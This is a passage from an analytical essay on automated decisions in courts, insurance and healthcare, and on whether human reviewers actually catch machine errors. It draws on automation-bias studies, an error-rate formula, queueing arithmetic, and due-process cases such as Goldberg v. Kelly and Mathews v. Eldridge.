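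| System | What the software produces | Who signs | What a party can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian payment orders | The order and the letters | Nobody has to | Anything, by objecting in time; afterwards only on limited grounds |
| Latvian debt orders | The order and the warning | Nobody; the order carries an electronic seal | Anything, by objecting in time; afterwards a court can correct the system's mistakes |
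| AAA's AI arbitrator | Summaries and a draft award | A human arbitrator | The summaries beforehand; the award only for serious faults such as fraud or partiality |
| Frauke | Extracted facts and suggested passages | The judge | The judgment, if the claim is large enough or the court permits an appeal |
| Taiwan's drafting tool | A draft criminal judgment | The judge | The judgment, through the ordinary appeal |

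### Is there a right to a human judge?

In a speech to the Law Society of Scotland in June 2023, Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued for letting machines decide some cases. He expected them to start with very minor disputes, and has since pointed to largely mechanical decisions, such as working out compensation from a published scale. His conditions were that the parties must know which decisions a machine made and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He also thought people might never accept machines deciding intensely personal matters, such as the welfare of a child.

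The case for automated rulings with appeal to a judge is strongest where the alternative is a long wait. A tenant who needs her deposit to rent another flat may prefer a correct answer from a program today to a judge's answer in nine months. Small claims often cost more to argue than they are worth, so requiring a judge for each one may in practice leave many people without a remedy.

In a 2025 report to the General Assembly, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, interprets the human right to an independent and impartial tribunal as requiring a human judge. Lord Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, also holds that judging needs a human. On this view, judges do more than apply rules to facts. They can see that a rule produces an absurd result in a case its drafters never imagined, can be persuaded to change the law, and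 answer personally for their decisions. A court that buys an automated system from a software company may also lose some of its independence, because the company and whoever pays it decide how the system works.

Official guidance mostly agrees with them. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in December 2025, treat AI as an aid to judges and call for human oversight and openness about its use. They are not binding, and the Blavatnik School found no Estonian law or policy that implements them. In India, the Kerala High Court issued a stricter policy for its district courts in July 2025. It limits judges to approved tools and prohibits them from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, so they couldn't use a tool like Taiwan's. Judges who break the rules can face disciplinary action.

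In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a human decision is not valuable in itself. He says people who complain about machines' errors, prejudices and hidden reasoning usually overlook the same faults in humans, which can be harder to measure and correct. Sending every disputed case to a person could make the results worse. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system whose designers have tested and adjusted it for accuracy, equal treatment and privacy.

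Research on bail decisions gives Huq some support, since most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse predictions than the tool when they overrode it. But a court that decides whether a loan contract is unfair isn't making a forecast, and nobody can later check its ruling against what happened.

Each side's arguments fit some cases better than others. The argument from dignity is that a person deserves to be heard by someone who can understand what losing a home or a child means. This is persuasive when the person has something to say, but has little to do with a debtor who agrees that he owes €600. In Latvia, a judge who only checked the form didn't hear the debtor either.

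A program that follows fixed rules can show exactly why it rejected a claim, while a tired judge using a standard paragraph may not. A language model can write several pages of fluent reasons, but they may not match how it reached the result. If a judge signs them without working through the case, the losing party may get an explanation that reflects neither the model's process nor the judge's own reasoning.

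Legitimacy depends partly on telling people who or what decided their case. Estonia would fail Vos's first condition because debtors had to guess that software produced their orders. A sentence in each letter saying so would easily fix that.

The savings in time and money are shared unevenly. Creditors gain first because they get enforceable orders cheaply and quickly. Latvia's justice ministry expects automation to free judges for cases with a genuine dispute, which would help everyone waiting for a judge. But cheap orders may also attract more claims. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 applications last year, 2.5 times as many as in 2023, according to bb.lv. Other causes must explain that rise, which came before full automation, but a faster procedure is unlikely to reverse it.

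One sensible way to divide cases between automated systems and judges is by whether they require judgment about a disputed question. If both sides in a debt case accept the facts and the outcome depends only on a date or an amount, it is hard to see what the debtor gains from a judge's signature. The argument for a human judge is much stronger when someone disputes the facts or a rule needs interpreting. However, when a debtor doesn't respond, the court can't tell whether they accept the debt.

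### When the defendant never answers

Automated orders treat silence as agreement. That is often correct, since many people who ignore a claim do owe the money. Others don't understand the letter, never receive it, assume they can't win, or are too ill or ashamed to open it.

Many people don't respond to lawsuits even when no automation is involved. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) that more than 70 percent of American debt collection lawsuits in places with data ended in default judgments, mostly because the defendant didn't respond. Those courts had judges, so having a judge available is not enough to make people respond.

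Suppose creditors file 1,000 claims, 900 of them correct and 100 for money that the debtor doesn't owe. Twenty of the 100 people wrongly pursued object, as do 30 of the other 900. A judge hears these 50 cases and decides every one correctly. The court still issues 950 orders against people who didn't object, and 80 of those orders are wrong. Quicker hearings wouldn't change that number either.

In Estonia, judges noticed that many payment orders came from lenders that hadn't properly checked whether their customers could afford the loan. Courts must examine this in consumer credit cases, but they can't do so in a procedure without evidence. The courts therefore agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. "We're just creating more debtors," said Härmand, who by then headed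 the civil division of the court in Harju, the county around Tallinn.

The man in Tartu would benefit from that decision even if he had never opened his letter. No individual appeal would have achieved as much, because the people who most needed help weren't appealing. The decision came about because judges could see many cases at once and had the authority to stop them. A fully automated system would need someone deliberately assigned to that job.

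EU law already requires courts to check some consumer contracts for unfair terms without waiting for an objection. Under a Spanish rule, judges in payment order cases couldn't examine an unfair interest term unless the consumer objected. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a case about a car loan, the Court of Justice held that this rule was unlawful where the court had the information it needed, partly because many consumers wouldn't object. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) has since published an analysis of how Estonian courts should check for unfair terms and irresponsible lending on their own initiative, and of what follows if they don't.

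Under the Spanish ruling, the court is required to act only when it has the necessary information. This creates an awkward incentive to design a procedure that doesn't ask for the contract, since the court then has less to examine. The obvious remedy is to make the lender upload the contract and its record of checking the customer's income.

Software could do part of the checking. Estonian lenders have asked for clear, automatic checks on responsible lending, according to Baltic News. A program could compare the interest rate with a legal limit, reject a petition that has no income check attached, and send anything unusual to a judge. A person would still have to decide whether the income check was good enough.

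A court could also have a judge review a random sample of uncontested cases. In the example above, a sample of 50 unanswered claims would contain about four wrong ones. Those four would show the court that it had a problem, and probably which creditors were causing it, though the other 76 would remain undetected. Huq's standard also requires something like this, since nobody can call a system well calibrated without knowing how often its unchallenged orders are wrong. Latvia's new law lets a court correct the system's mistakes on its own initiative, but a court can use that power only if someone there reviews cases in which the debtor didn't respond.

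## What makes a reviewer correct the machine's errors

If a court assigns a judge to check its software's orders, she will correct some of the wrong ones but may also reverse some that were right. Her checks could therefore leave more people with a wrong decision than if no one had checked.

Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

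*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The errors left after review are the machine errors the reviewer misses plus the errors she adds. If a machine makes errors in 500 of 10,000 cases and the reviewer corrects half of them, 250 remain. If she also wrongly changes 3 percent of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 errors, and the error rate rises from 5 percent to 5.35 percent. If she wrongly changes only 1 percent, she adds 95, and the rate instead falls to 3.45 percent.

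Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The more accurate the machine, the fewer correct outputs the reviewer can wrongly change before review stops reducing errors. The table gives this limit for a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors.

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before review adds errors |
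|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who was useful when the software was new could start to do harm after an upgrade, even if she works exactly as before.

Reviewers also make errors. *Man and machine* cites studies in which judges showed hindsight bias and shifted their estimates towards a number they had just seen. It also cites extreme differences between judges who were randomly assigned asylum cases. If two judges would decide the same case differently and only one answer is right, one of them would either miss a machine's error or override its correct output.

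The formula counts every error equally, though some do far more harm than others. Suppose the 250 corrections all give patients like the woman with the broken hip the rehabilitation they need, while the 285 new errors all make an insurer pay for care that patients could have managed without. Total errors would rise, but most people would still want the review. Total errors can also fall while the more harmful kind increases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of the machine's predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases in which people miss a problem that is there.

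### When the machine is usually right

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors and ten trainee specialists to diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. Three months later the same doctors diagnosed the photographs again, this time with an AI's diagnosis beside each one. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 of the 100.

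In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors then accepted the AI's answer in 395 (79.2 percent), and 95.9 percent of those final diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, they were right 31.7 percent of the time. These doctors would have made fewer mistakes if they had accepted the AI's answer more often, even though their acceptance rate could already look like rubber-stamping.

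The doctors' error rate was 36 percent without the AI and 9.9 percent with its help. But the AI alone was wrong in only 5 percent of cases, so as reviewers the doctors nearly doubled its error rate.

The published counts are detailed enough to estimate *c* and *f*. The AI was wrong on five images, each shown to 13 doctors, and the doctors corrected between 33 and 38 of those 65 wrong answers, a little over half. They also gave a wrong diagnosis in about 100 of the 1,235 assessments in which the AI was right, or roughly 8 percent, far above the 2.6 percent in the table. In 33 of those cases, the doctor had agreed with the AI's correct answer the first time and gave a different one three months later, which the researchers attributed to ordinary inconsistency.

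The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two experts agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones, and the doctors could not ask patients about pain or hearing loss. All the doctors worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of their improvement may come from memory or practice.

### How wrong answers mislead experts

Researchers measure automation bias directly by deliberately including errors in the machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

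When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. In the formula, *c* was about 20 percent for the first group and 45 percent for the second, so even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors.

Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than with none.

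Doctors may be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real consultations. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The physicians evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

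Researchers have tested some proposed remedies in experiments, mainly having reviewers make an initial judgment and giving them independent information. The evidence on expertise and training is weaker, and there is very little on time, authority or penalties for disagreeing.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Someone who has already reached a conclusion should be harder to mislead. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their rating before seeing an AI's assessment, and half gave it afterwards. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers made its assessment of the third case wrong.

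In that case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The people who judged first then saw the assessment too, and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43.2 percent of their answers were right, compared with 34.2 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the machine's wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", so the error mostly made people doubt what they had read.

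A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who saw it first put it at 28. After everyone had seen the AI's wrong assessments, about three in ten people in each group got all three of those cases right.

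People therefore judge better when they decide before seeing the AI's answer, but they tend to lose that benefit if they can then revise their decision alone. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to an outside auditor or a committee for a final decision. They didn't test that arrangement, but it follows naturally from their results.

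The evidence from medicine is less favourable. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

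These results don't contradict the Spanish ones, because Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors. When advice is mostly good, people gain by relying on it, and committing to an answer early may interfere with that. Among physicians who followed the instructions, judging first also added 92 seconds to cases that lasted more than ten minutes. Even a fraction of that is a lot for a nurse who has three to five minutes to make a triage decision.

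Relying on AI is less risky when it only does the writing. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a federal judge in Texas who, in areas of law he knows well, sometimes reaches his decision before having AI draft the ruling. The draft can still contain mistakes, but it can't influence a decision he has already made.

### Information the machine did not supply

A reviewer who sees only the machine's answer has little basis for correcting it. The insurer's physician, for example, can't find the mistake in the hip patient's file without the therapist's note.

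Many systems cite sources to help reviewers catch errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language-model assistant that searches medical texts and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries answered dermatology questions, then saw the assistant's answer and judged whether the citations supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

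In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. The result still makes sense, because the assistant chose the evidence for its own wrong answer and the physicians had no separate check.

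Explanations have the same weakness. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which clinicians were right 61.7 percent of the time when shown deliberately biased AI predictions and 63.9 percent when explanations were added, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

A warning from a different source seems to work better. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from other families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence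 interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The other models may also be worse at catching natural mistakes than planted ones, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. But the traffic light is a fairly cheap safeguard, and the physicians didn't have to change how they worked.

The reviewer's answer can also influence the AI, which may just repeat it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently even when the physician had answered first. In a sample of those cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore collect both answers before sharing either.

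### Expertise, training and time

Experience improves people's judgment about when to disagree with the AI, but not enough to make every disagreement worthwhile. In the eardrum study, professors who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for junior trainees. But the professors also rejected it more often, and their final accuracy was 89.7 percent, below the senior trainees' 93.8 percent. The study included only three professors, so that gap may reflect those individuals more than their experience.

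AI errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Physicians offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those offered error-free ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

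Pakistan has also run the largest experiment with judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. According to The Decoder, a language model rated their rulings better in 59 percent of paired comparisons, against 42 percent for judges without the assistant. Two lawyers checked the ratings. The result is encouraging about the quality of the rulings, but it doesn't directly show whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

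Time is probably the condition that institutions neglect most. Cigna's doctors, for example, couldn't have checked a claim in 1.2 seconds. There is little experimental evidence on the effect of time limits, however. Yi and colleagues set a limit of one minute per image, but the doctors typically took three seconds and reached the limit in only three readings with the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check. By that reasoning, a short deadline should do the most damage when reviewers have to find the evidence in a long file.

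### Authority and the price of disagreeing

Many participants in these experiments followed the machine's answer when it was wrong, even though all of them were free to reject it. Reviewers need the power to override the machine to correct its errors, but having that power doesn't ensure that they will use it when they should.

What happens to reviewers when they override a system also affects whether they do it. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. They disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. An official acting alone can confirm the estimate, but a second person must validate any change.

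That extra step may explain part of the low rate of disagreement. In the Spanish experiments, where changing the answer took only another click, far fewer people went along with the machine's errors. But those errors contradicted obvious evidence, whereas an official can't tell from a file which inmate will reoffend. A proper test would randomly vary how hard it is to disagree, for example by requiring a second signature for changes in half the cases and for a random sample of all decisions in the other half. Nobody seems to have run one. Until someone does, employers should at least avoid penalties like those naviHealth's staff reportedly faced for missing its software's predictions.

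### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images to check whether screeners notice them. An insurer could similarly test a physician, without affecting anyone's care, by taking closed files with known correct answers, attaching a wrong recommendation to some of them, and mixing all of them into the physician's queue.

The test should also include correct recommendations, since a physician who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Corrections are easier to measure than spoiled cases. If a physician catches 25 of 50 planted errors, *c* is probably between 36 and 64 percent. But 100 correct files are too few to tell whether *f* is 1 percent or 3 percent, because the expected difference is only two files. The insurer would need about 1,000, most easily obtained by pooling several reviewers' results.

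Such tests could also correct a bias in the research. Experimenters typically plant errors in a third to a half of cases, while a good system may err in 5% or fewer. Reviewers who have just seen 50 correct answers in a row may be less alert than any participant in these studies. Experiments show that planted errors can measure automation bias, but they do not show whether regular testing helps people resist it.

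### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that all these policies depend on, because reviewers defer to wrong outputs, reject correct ones and give too much weight to the factors the machine emphasises.

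Reviewers may miss an algorithm's errors partly because review can be harder than the original job. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes. Ben Green thinks better design could help, and mentions having reviewers make their own judgment first as a promising idea, but he doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem.

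Green's second, political argument is that when a law permits a faulty system as long as a human oversees it, the human's presence makes the system acceptable without making it better. His example is the Loomis case, in which the Wisconsin court worried about the accuracy of COMPAS but left judges to correct for any errors. The court also approved the use of the score on the grounds that it hadn't changed Loomis's sentence. But a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences.

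Oversight also determines who gets the blame. After a facial recognition system in Detroit led police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind it blamed the officers. The police chief agreed that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers made a serious mistake, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong. The detective and his commanding officer were the ones who faced discipline.

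Green would require an agency to show in a written report, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision, that it works well enough, and that there is evidence for the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the report, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. If managers expect staff to override an algorithm constantly, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

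Green's argument about responsibility is persuasive. A nurse shouldn't take the blame for a triage tool her hospital never tested. But the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Dane County's commissioners did better than their risk tool would have done alone, and Green himself cites a study of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. How well people correct an algorithm depends on the task and on what information they have that the algorithm lacks.

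### What average accuracy hides

Defenders of human review can also object that total error is the wrong measure. Suppose an insurer's model decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The 10,000 cases include 100 patients who, like the hip patient, live with someone too ill to help them. The model counts these patients as having help at home and wrongly refuses 60 of them.

A reviewer who asks about each patient's home corrects 50 of those refusals but introduces 50 errors elsewhere. The total number of errors is still 500, so by the formula she has made no improvement. But the error rate among the 100 patients falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, while the rate for everyone else rises from 4.4 to 4.9 percent. Many people would call that fairer, because the errors no longer fall so heavily on one small group.

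Green would add the missing fact to the model. That works once somebody has noticed that it is missing, but the first to notice may be a reviewer who talks to families. Other facts are too unusual for anyone to plan for.

Fairness also includes how people are treated. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. Someone who loses a case may still value having put it to a person who could have changed the result. But a reviewer can easily reassure people without reading their files, which is what Green worries about.

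Reviewers' discretion does not always help the people a model overlooks, as the racial gap in Kentucky judges' overrides showed. An institution that defends review on grounds of fairness should therefore publish how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and overturn right ones for different groups.

It could also give reviewers a narrower job. A physician who looks for facts the software has no field for, or checks its inputs against the original records, has a specific reason for each change, while one who second-guesses every estimate will make many correct ones wrong. For the hip patient, someone needs to find the therapist's note and ask who is at home, and neither task requires predicting recovery better than the model does.

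## How quickly a person can reach a human

The therapist's note helps the hip patient only if somebody finds it before she has to leave the rehabilitation unit. Human review protects a person if it ends before the harm becomes irreversible, or if the institution suspends its decision during the review.

The review is only part of the time that matters. The person first has to receive the decision, understand it, collect evidence and ask for a review, and afterwards somebody has to act on the result. A three-day review comes too late for a patient who learns of a refusal two days before her cover ends.

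### What the deadlines promise

| Situation | Time limit | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in an emergency department | No general limit in US law; Canadian triage guidelines recommend reassessing a level 4 patient every 60 minutes | A new assessment by a nurse |
| Urgent prior authorization, 2026 | 72 hours | The insurer's first decision |
| Standard prior authorization, 2026 | 7 calendar days in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care; 15 days in ACA marketplace plans | The insurer's first decision |
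| Urgent Medicare Advantage appeal | 72 hours | The insurer's second decision |
| End of payment for nursing-facility care | At least 2 days' notice; the patient must appeal by noon on the day before payment stops; a decision by the end of the day after the reviewer has the necessary information | A decision by an independent reviewer |
| Arrest without a warrant in the US | Normally 48 hours | A judge's ruling on whether the police had sufficient grounds |
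| Request under the GDPR | One month, or up to three for complex requests | The organisation's answer |

In 2026, the seven-day limit replaced a 14-day limit for insurers in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care, according to KFF. The 72-hour limit applies when a longer wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. Medicare Advantage insurers can extend either limit by up to 14 days in some circumstances, such as when they need more medical records.

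The 48-hour limit for a judge to review an arrest comes from a 1991 Supreme Court case, *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*. It protects defendants less than it seems to, because the judge can rule from police paperwork without seeing the defendant, and decides whether the arrest was justified, not whether to grant bail. The 23-year-old accused of shoplifting could spend two nights in jail before that ruling, and even then no one may have read the hospital record that explains his missed hearing.

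### What a median response time hides

Insurers usually answer well within these limits. KFF found that the median response time for standard requests in 2025 was about one day in all three markets it examined. For urgent requests, the median was just under 10 hours in Medicare Advantage, about 19 hours in Medicaid managed care and one day in the ACA marketplaces. Some insurers were slower, including CareSource in Medicaid and Molina in the marketplaces, which each took a median of four days to answer standard requests.

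The median decision time doesn't show how long the slower half of requests take. Suppose software approves 80 of 100 requests within minutes and a physician takes ten days to decide each of the other 20. The median is a few minutes and the mean is about two days. Both are well under a seven-day limit, but the insurer has missed that limit for every patient whose request needed a human.

Insurers have to publish the median and mean decision times, but not the share of requests they decide late. They also don't have to report approvals and refusals separately, so the public can't tell how long people wait for a physician's review. The figures also exclude any time a patient spends appealing. In a 2025 KFF poll, 24 percent of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years. An American Medical Association survey reported by Becker's ASC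 found that 93 percent of physicians thought prior authorization at least sometimes delays care, and 82 percent thought it at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment. Physicians dislike the paperwork and may notice the bad cases most, but all of these answers could be accurate even if the median decision takes one day.

Regulators can check individual files. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, found recurring problems with prior authorization and appeals in its latest audits of private Medicare plans, according to EIN Presswire's *CMS releases 2025 report on program audits, enforcement for Medicare Advantage*. It fined the plans a total of about $1.54 million, mostly for errors in what patients pay and other payment failures.

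### Why a busy reviewer suddenly falls behind

Waits can grow sharply even if reviewers work as fast as ever. The simplest formula for a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to its decision:

*W* = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can decide 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive each hour, the average turnaround is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes. If 9.5 arrive, less than a fifth more, the turnaround quadruples to 2 hours. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, it is 10 hours. At 10 or more, the backlog grows for as long as that rate continues.

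Cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with nothing to do at nine o'clock can't use that time to handle the rush at eleven. The busier she is on average, the fewer quiet periods she has to catch up.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, that cases arrive at random, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that the arrival and review rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle, and that review times vary, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took six minutes, people would wait half as long for their turn, though the wait would still climb steeply near capacity. Real appeals often arrive in batches after an agency sends out its letters, which makes waits longer.

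Automation can overwhelm a review office by speeding up decisions without speeding up reviews. In a hypothetical agency, staff issue 100 refusals an hour, and 8 percent lead to a request for review. Software then raises the number of refusals to 119 an hour. The same 8 percent now produces about 9.5 requests an hour, and turnaround rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours. At 125 refusals an hour, requests reach 10 an hour and the office can't keep up. This can happen even if people are no more likely to appeal and the software is as accurate as the staff.

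When software settles the easy cases, the reviewer is left with harder ones. If each takes ten minutes instead of six, she can decide only six an hour.

The reviewer's managers can shorten the wait by having her read less. At three minutes a case, her capacity doubles to 20 cases an hour, and the turnaround at 9.5 arrivals an hour falls below six minutes. This is the cheapest remedy, but it can lead to reviewers signing decisions in batches, as happened at Cigna. It is better to have reviewers share a queue. At six minutes a case, two reviewers who each receive 8 cases an hour have an average turnaround of 30 minutes if they work separately, but about 17 if they share one queue.

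An office can also let urgent cases jump the queue. If one of the 9.5 cases each hour is urgent and the reviewer interrupts other work to handle it, urgent cases take under 7 minutes on average and the others take 2 hours and 13 minutes instead of 2 hours. This is well worth doing if somebody can tell which cases are urgent. If the software has underestimated a patient's urgency, that patient may end up at the back of this queue too.

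### Payments that continue during a challenge

Suspending a decision until the review ends, which lawyers call interim relief, makes a slow review much less dangerous because the person keeps their benefit, treatment or liberty in the meantime.

The leading American case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their payments, and they could object in writing. They could not appear in person before an official or question witnesses until after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this was too late, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on in the meantime and would struggle to contest the decision while trying to find food and rent.

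The court required a hearing before the cut. The recipient must get notice with reasons and a chance to speak, present evidence and confront opposing witnesses. An impartial official must make the decision and explain it. Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the state doesn't have to provide one.

Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that governments would respond by investigating people more thoroughly before granting benefits. Fewer families would wrongly lose payments, but more would go without aid while waiting for their first one. His point still applies, because interim relief favours people who already receive benefits over those still applying.

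### How much hearing, and when

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to extend the Goldberg rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had lost his payments after officials reviewed a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. He could have a full hearing, but only after the payments stopped. The court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
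- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help;
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

The court thought disability benefits differed from welfare because people don't have to be poor to receive them, and someone who lost them could apply for welfare. It also thought officials could judge written medical reports fairly reliably without hearing the person speak. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his family had ended up sleeping in one bed. The majority accepted that a final decision could take more than a year.

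Suppose a mother of two receives $600 a month in welfare, and a program stops the payments because it confuses her with another woman of the same name who has wage records. She could lose her rent money, a name match is unreliable evidence, and a short conversation would probably expose the mistake. If a hearing takes two months, continuing her payments costs the agency $1,200, some of which it may recover if she turns out to be ineligible. All three factors favour a hearing before the payments stop.

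Suppose the agency cuts off 1,000 such families, 200 of them by mistake, and all of them ask for a hearing. If it keeps paying everyone during the two-month wait, $960,000 goes to the 800 families who aren't entitled to it, while stopping all payments withholds $240,000 from the 200 who are. Continuing the payments is still right if withholding a dollar that a poor family needs for rent does more than four times as much harm as wrongly paying one out, which seems likely when the result can be eviction. Holding the hearings in one month would halve both sums, so the agency also has a financial reason to review quickly.

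The hip patient's case leads to the same conclusion. If she goes home too early, she may fall, and no later payment can undo that. Her file has the wrong walking distance, which one phone call to the therapist would correct. Keeping her longer would cost the insurer only a few more days of care.

She may not be able to enforce this in court, because the constitutional right to due process binds governments. In a 1999 case about workers' compensation, the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment for a treatment while it was under review. The three factors are still a sensible guide for setting the deadlines.

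Medicare's rules give a patient a quick review but little financial protection while she waits for the decision. If the notice arrives on Monday morning and payment ends on Wednesday, her family has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. If she stays past Wednesday and loses, she may have to pay for the extra days, so she depends on the reviewer finishing before payment ends.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

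A patient asking for a new treatment has no existing payment to continue, so speed matters even more. In a trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), Medicare is testing how quickly companies using AI can answer such requests. The trial began in January 2026 and should run until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

WISeR brings prior authorization to 13 kinds of service in traditional Medicare, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services that it considers prone to waste or fraud. Average spending per skin substitute service, for example, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

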